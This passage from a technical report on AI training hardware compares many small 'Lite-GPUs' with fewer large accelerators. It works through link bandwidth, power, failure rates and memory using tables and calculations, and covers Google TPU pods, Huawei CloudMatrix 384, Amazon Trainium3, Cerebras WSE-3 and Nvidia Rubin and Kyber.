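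Reading a prompt is the closer match to training, because it resembles a forward pass over many tokens. On that task the customised chip gained 4 to 5 percent, although its clock was 10 percent faster. By this report's calculation, its efficiency relative to peak speed was therefore about 5 percent below the H100's. Canakci and colleagues don't model training, which adds a backward pass, gradient exchanges and thousands more devices. They also leave the total cost of a Lite-GPU cluster to later work, so they have not yet shown a saving for either use.

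### Quarter-size chips in a training run

The formulas from earlier sections give a rough idea of how Lite-GPUs would train Llama 3.1 405B. Meta split each multiplication among eight H100s, which adds about 21 percent to the computing time at peak speed. Suppose 32 Lite-GPUs take their place. Each one does a quarter of the arithmetic but sends slightly more data than a whole H100 did:

| Devices sharing each multiplication | Link bandwidth per device, one way | Time spent exchanging activations |
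|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 450 GB/s | 21% of computing time |
| 32 plain Lite-GPUs | 112.5 GB/s | 93% |
| 32 Lite-GPUs with doubled links | 225 GB/s | 46% |
| 32 Lite-GPUs with links that match the H100 group | about 500 GB/s | 21% |

The percentages are calculated from the earlier formula. A Lite-GPU would thus need faster links than a full H100 to match it at tensor parallelism. Four Lite-GPUs would need 4.4 times the H100's total link bandwidth but have only twice its total chip edge length, so optical links would have to supply the remaining bandwidth.

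Those links would also use more power. At 5 to 10 picojoules per bit, the links of four Lite-GPUs sending 500 GB/s each would use 80 to 160 W, compared with 18 W for an H100's copper links at 450 GB/s. An H100 draws about 700 W in total. The switches would also use more power, because they would have to carry 4.4 times as much traffic.

A developer could instead keep splitting each multiplication across eight devices and run four times as many groups. Activation traffic would still take 21 percent of computing time, or about 10 percent with doubled links. But the batch would have to grow from 17 million to 67 million tokens to occupy all 65,536 devices. Each device would also hold the same 6 GB of weights as one of Meta's H100s, but with 20 GB of memory instead of 80, so it would lose most of the room that Meta used for storing activations.

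Thinner slices are less of a problem if the designer uses the extra chip edge for memory bandwidth. Splitting one of Lamy-Poirier's 25,600-wide matrices among 64 devices instead of 16 lowers the arithmetic intensity from about 950 to 340 FLOP per byte. An H100 needs about 295 in 16-bit arithmetic, so a plain Lite-GPU would have almost no margin. With doubled memory bandwidth, it needs only about 150 (new calculations). Lamy-Poirier's argument about memory bandwidth therefore still applies, but with tensor parallelism over many small devices, the difficulty becomes communication over the links between them.

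Mixture-of-experts models suit small devices better. DeepSeek-V3's largest batch had more than seven sequences for each of its 2,048 GPUs, so 8,192 quarter-size chips would still get almost two sequences each without any tensor parallelism. The expert traffic per token would not grow much either. The drawback is again that each device has less work. Nvidia's weight-gathering method slowed down sharply when each GPU processed fewer sequences at a time, which is more likely with smaller chips.

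### Waiting and failures

More devices also mean more waiting for the slowest one, which is why fewer GPUs with more bandwidth each did better in simulations by Devraj and colleagues. Small chips that run cooler might vary less in speed, but nobody has measured this because no Lite-GPU exists.

Canakci and colleagues count it as an advantage that a broken Lite-GPU removes only a quarter as much computing power as a broken larger GPU. They acknowledge that software often wastes this benefit, because when one GPU fails, today's serving systems usually take offline the whole group that holds a copy of the model.

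An ordinary synchronised training run has the same weakness on a larger scale. One failed device can stop the whole cluster, so the number of failures matters more than how much hardware each one disables. If every device failed once a year, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would have a failure about every 32 minutes, and a cluster of 65,536 quarter-size GPUs about every 8 minutes (new calculations). Smaller chips should fail less often, but probably not four times less often, because each still has its own links, memory and power supply.

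Smaller devices could last longer if they run cooler. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports Google's rule that chip wear roughly doubles for every 10 to 15°C rise in temperature. Spares would also cost less, since one spare for eight H100s adds 12.5 percent to the hardware, while one for 32 Lite-GPUs adds about 3 percent.

### Google's pods of thousands of chips

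Lamy-Poirier thought that engineers could lift the limit of 16 GPUs per fast domain because tensor parallelism needs only a ring of links. In his calculations, doing so raised the largest model that A100s could train in a month from 4.5 trillion to 40 trillion parameters.

Google's TPU pods connect chips in a three-dimensional torus, where each chip links to six neighbours and every row wraps around into a ring. Xu and colleagues list 9,216 chips in a pod of Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, and the TPU 8t pod has 9,600.

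Tensor parallelism becomes inefficient beyond a certain number of devices, even on a ring of unlimited length. By this report's calculation with the corrected formula, about 25 A100s could share a multiplication in Lamy-Poirier's 1.26-trillion-parameter model within his 25 percent limit on overhead. As in Nvidia's racks, the rest of the domain would be useful mainly for other traffic.

The torus suits dense models better than mixture-of-experts models, in which any chip may have to send tokens to any other. Gupta and Mugazambi count the links that data must cross between the two most distant chips. In a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, this is half of each ring:

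```
8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16 steps
```

In a full pod of 9,600 chips arranged as 20 × 20 × 24, the longest path between two chips would be 32 steps (calculated here). Google's other new chip, the TPU 8i for serving, has a network that connects about 1,000 chips in at most seven steps. Google kept the torus for training, where bandwidth matters more than delay, and doubled the speed of the links between chips. Developers can also shorten the distance that expert traffic travels by placing a layer's experts on neighbouring chips.

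A TPU 8t pod reaches 121 exaFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic. The same peak speed takes exactly 48 racks of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which allows a direct comparison between many smaller chips and fewer large ones (totals calculated from the makers' specifications):

| | One TPU 8t pod | 48 Vera Rubin racks |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 9,600 | 3,456 |
| Fast domains | 1 | 48 |
| Racks | 300 | 48 |
| HBM capacity | 2,070 TB | 995 TB |
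| HBM bandwidth | 63 PB/s | 66 PB/s |

Google's design has nearly three times as many chips and twice the memory, with about the same total memory bandwidth. It also keeps all the chips in one domain, although traffic between distant chips has to pass through many others. The specifications aren't enough to tell which machine would train a model faster or more cheaply. For power, Google says only that the chip uses about half as much per FLOP as Ironwood.

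Google's new serving chip has 288 GB of HBM, and its new training chip has 216 GB even though it does more arithmetic. ServeTheHome reports that Google said training needs a lot of arithmetic and connectivity, while serving needs more HBM for the same arithmetic. This matches Lamy-Poirier's ranking, but 216 GB is far more than the "small amount of fast memory" he thought sufficient, and slightly more than Ironwood has.

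Google also handles failures in such large pods with optical circuit switches, which redirect light between groups of chips. The switches can disconnect a broken chip and connect a spare, so the run can restart from its last saved state.

### Huawei, Amazon and Cerebras

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips through two levels of switches with optical links throughout. The next table compares it with other machines in 16-bit arithmetic. The totals per domain were calculated for this report from the specifications.

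| Machine | Chips per domain | PFLOP/s per chip | PFLOP/s per domain | HBM per domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 2.5 | 180 | 21 TB |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 4.0 | 288 | 21 TB |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.78 | 300 | 49 TB |
| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | 2.3 | 21,300 | 1,900 TB |

Huawei's system uses more than five times as many chips as a Vera Rubin rack to reach slightly higher 16-bit speed and over twice the memory. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the whole system draws about 560 kW and uses 2.3 times as much power per FLOP as a GB200 rack. That gap is poor evidence against small devices in general, because Huawei linked many weak chips when its older manufacturing technology kept it from getting stronger ones, and because each 910C is itself a package of two large dies.

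Amazon's Trainium3, released in December 2025, allows a fairer comparison. Its largest fast domain has 144 chips, each with about 2.5 PFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic and 144 GB of HBM. A GB300 has twice as much of each, but its rack has half as many chips, so both systems have about 360 PFLOP/s and 21 TB of HBM. Here the smaller chips do provide more total HBM bandwidth, roughly 700 TB/s compared with 576 TB/s for the GB300 rack, a difference of a little over 20 percent. A timed run of the same large model on both would show whether that outweighs the overhead of coordinating twice as many devices.

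Cerebras made the opposite choice with its WSE-3 chip, which takes up almost an entire silicon wafer, more than 50 times the area of an H100 die. Placing memory among the cores instead of at the edge gives it about 21,000 TB/s of memory bandwidth, more than a thousand times that of Rubin's HBM, so a big device need not be short of bandwidth. But the wafer holds only 44 GB, so large models' weights stay in external memory and stream in layer by layer. This resembles the arrangement Lamy-Poirier recommended, with a little fast memory and a larger store outside, but in the largest device anyone sells. Canakci and colleagues point to the yield, cost and power problems of making such chips.

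### Larger devices in larger domains

Most chip makers have enlarged both the device and the domain. Between the A100 and Rubin, Nvidia raised 16-bit speed per GPU 13-fold and HBM capacity from 80 to 288 GB. Its domain grew from at most 16 GPUs to 72. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes Rubin as having 336 billion transistors across two dies. Canakci and colleagues note that a single die has reached its maximum size, so makers now join several in one package.

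Large GPU packages make technical sense because each one acts as a small cluster with better links than any external network could provide, and Lite-GPUs lack those links. Xu and colleagues report that networks inside a chip or package have delays of a few to tens of nanoseconds and total bandwidth of up to tens of TB/s. Links between packages carry hundreds of GB/s to a few TB/s, and a collective over them takes microseconds.

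Power per FLOP has fallen as well. Nvidia expects a 100 MW site to run 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kW per GPU, including its share of the site's other power use. That comes to about 7 PFLOP/s per kilowatt in 8-bit arithmetic, compared with about 3 for a GB200 rack, counting only the rack's own power (new calculations). Better manufacturing and design account for some of the improvement, so the comparison doesn't show that larger devices save power because of their size.

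The larger device makes tensor parallelism harder. Rubin's 8-bit speed is 3.5 times the GB300's, but its NVLink bandwidth is only 1.7 times as high, at 1,500 GB/s in each direction. If the same layer were split the same way, communication would therefore take about twice as long relative to computation. The Hot Chips tutorial estimated that tensor parallelism would need 1,800 GB/s per GPU in late 2026, a little more than Rubin has.

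Nvidia projects that a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters will need a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as GB200s to train in the same time. Rubin's peak speed in 4-bit training is 3.5 times the GB200's, so reaching that figure would also take slightly better utilization. The best MLPerf speedups from the GB200 to the GB300 and from the GB300 to Rubin multiply to only 3.2, so the projection looks optimistic for now.

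Nvidia's next step is larger in both respects. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW* describes the 2025 plan for Rubin Ultra, a package with four maximum-size dies and 1 TB of HBM. A new rack called Kyber would hold 144 packages and draw 600 kW, or about 4.2 kW per package. The 576 in NVL576 originally counted dies, as heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) explains, but Nvidia has since used the name for a domain that spans several racks. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that Rubin Ultra would come in domains of 72, 144 and 576 GPUs, and that eight Kyber racks would later form a domain of 1,152. According to SemiAnalysis (2026), the two largest domains would be the first in which Nvidia uses co-packaged optics for scale-up links.

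Nvidia has reportedly delayed its Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra GPUs to 2028 because of problems with the midplane, the circuit board that connects the front and back of the rack (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, citing SemiAnalysis). Nvidia also dropped a stopgap design after customers objected, which leaves it without a proven way to connect more Rubin Ultra GPUs than its current rack holds.
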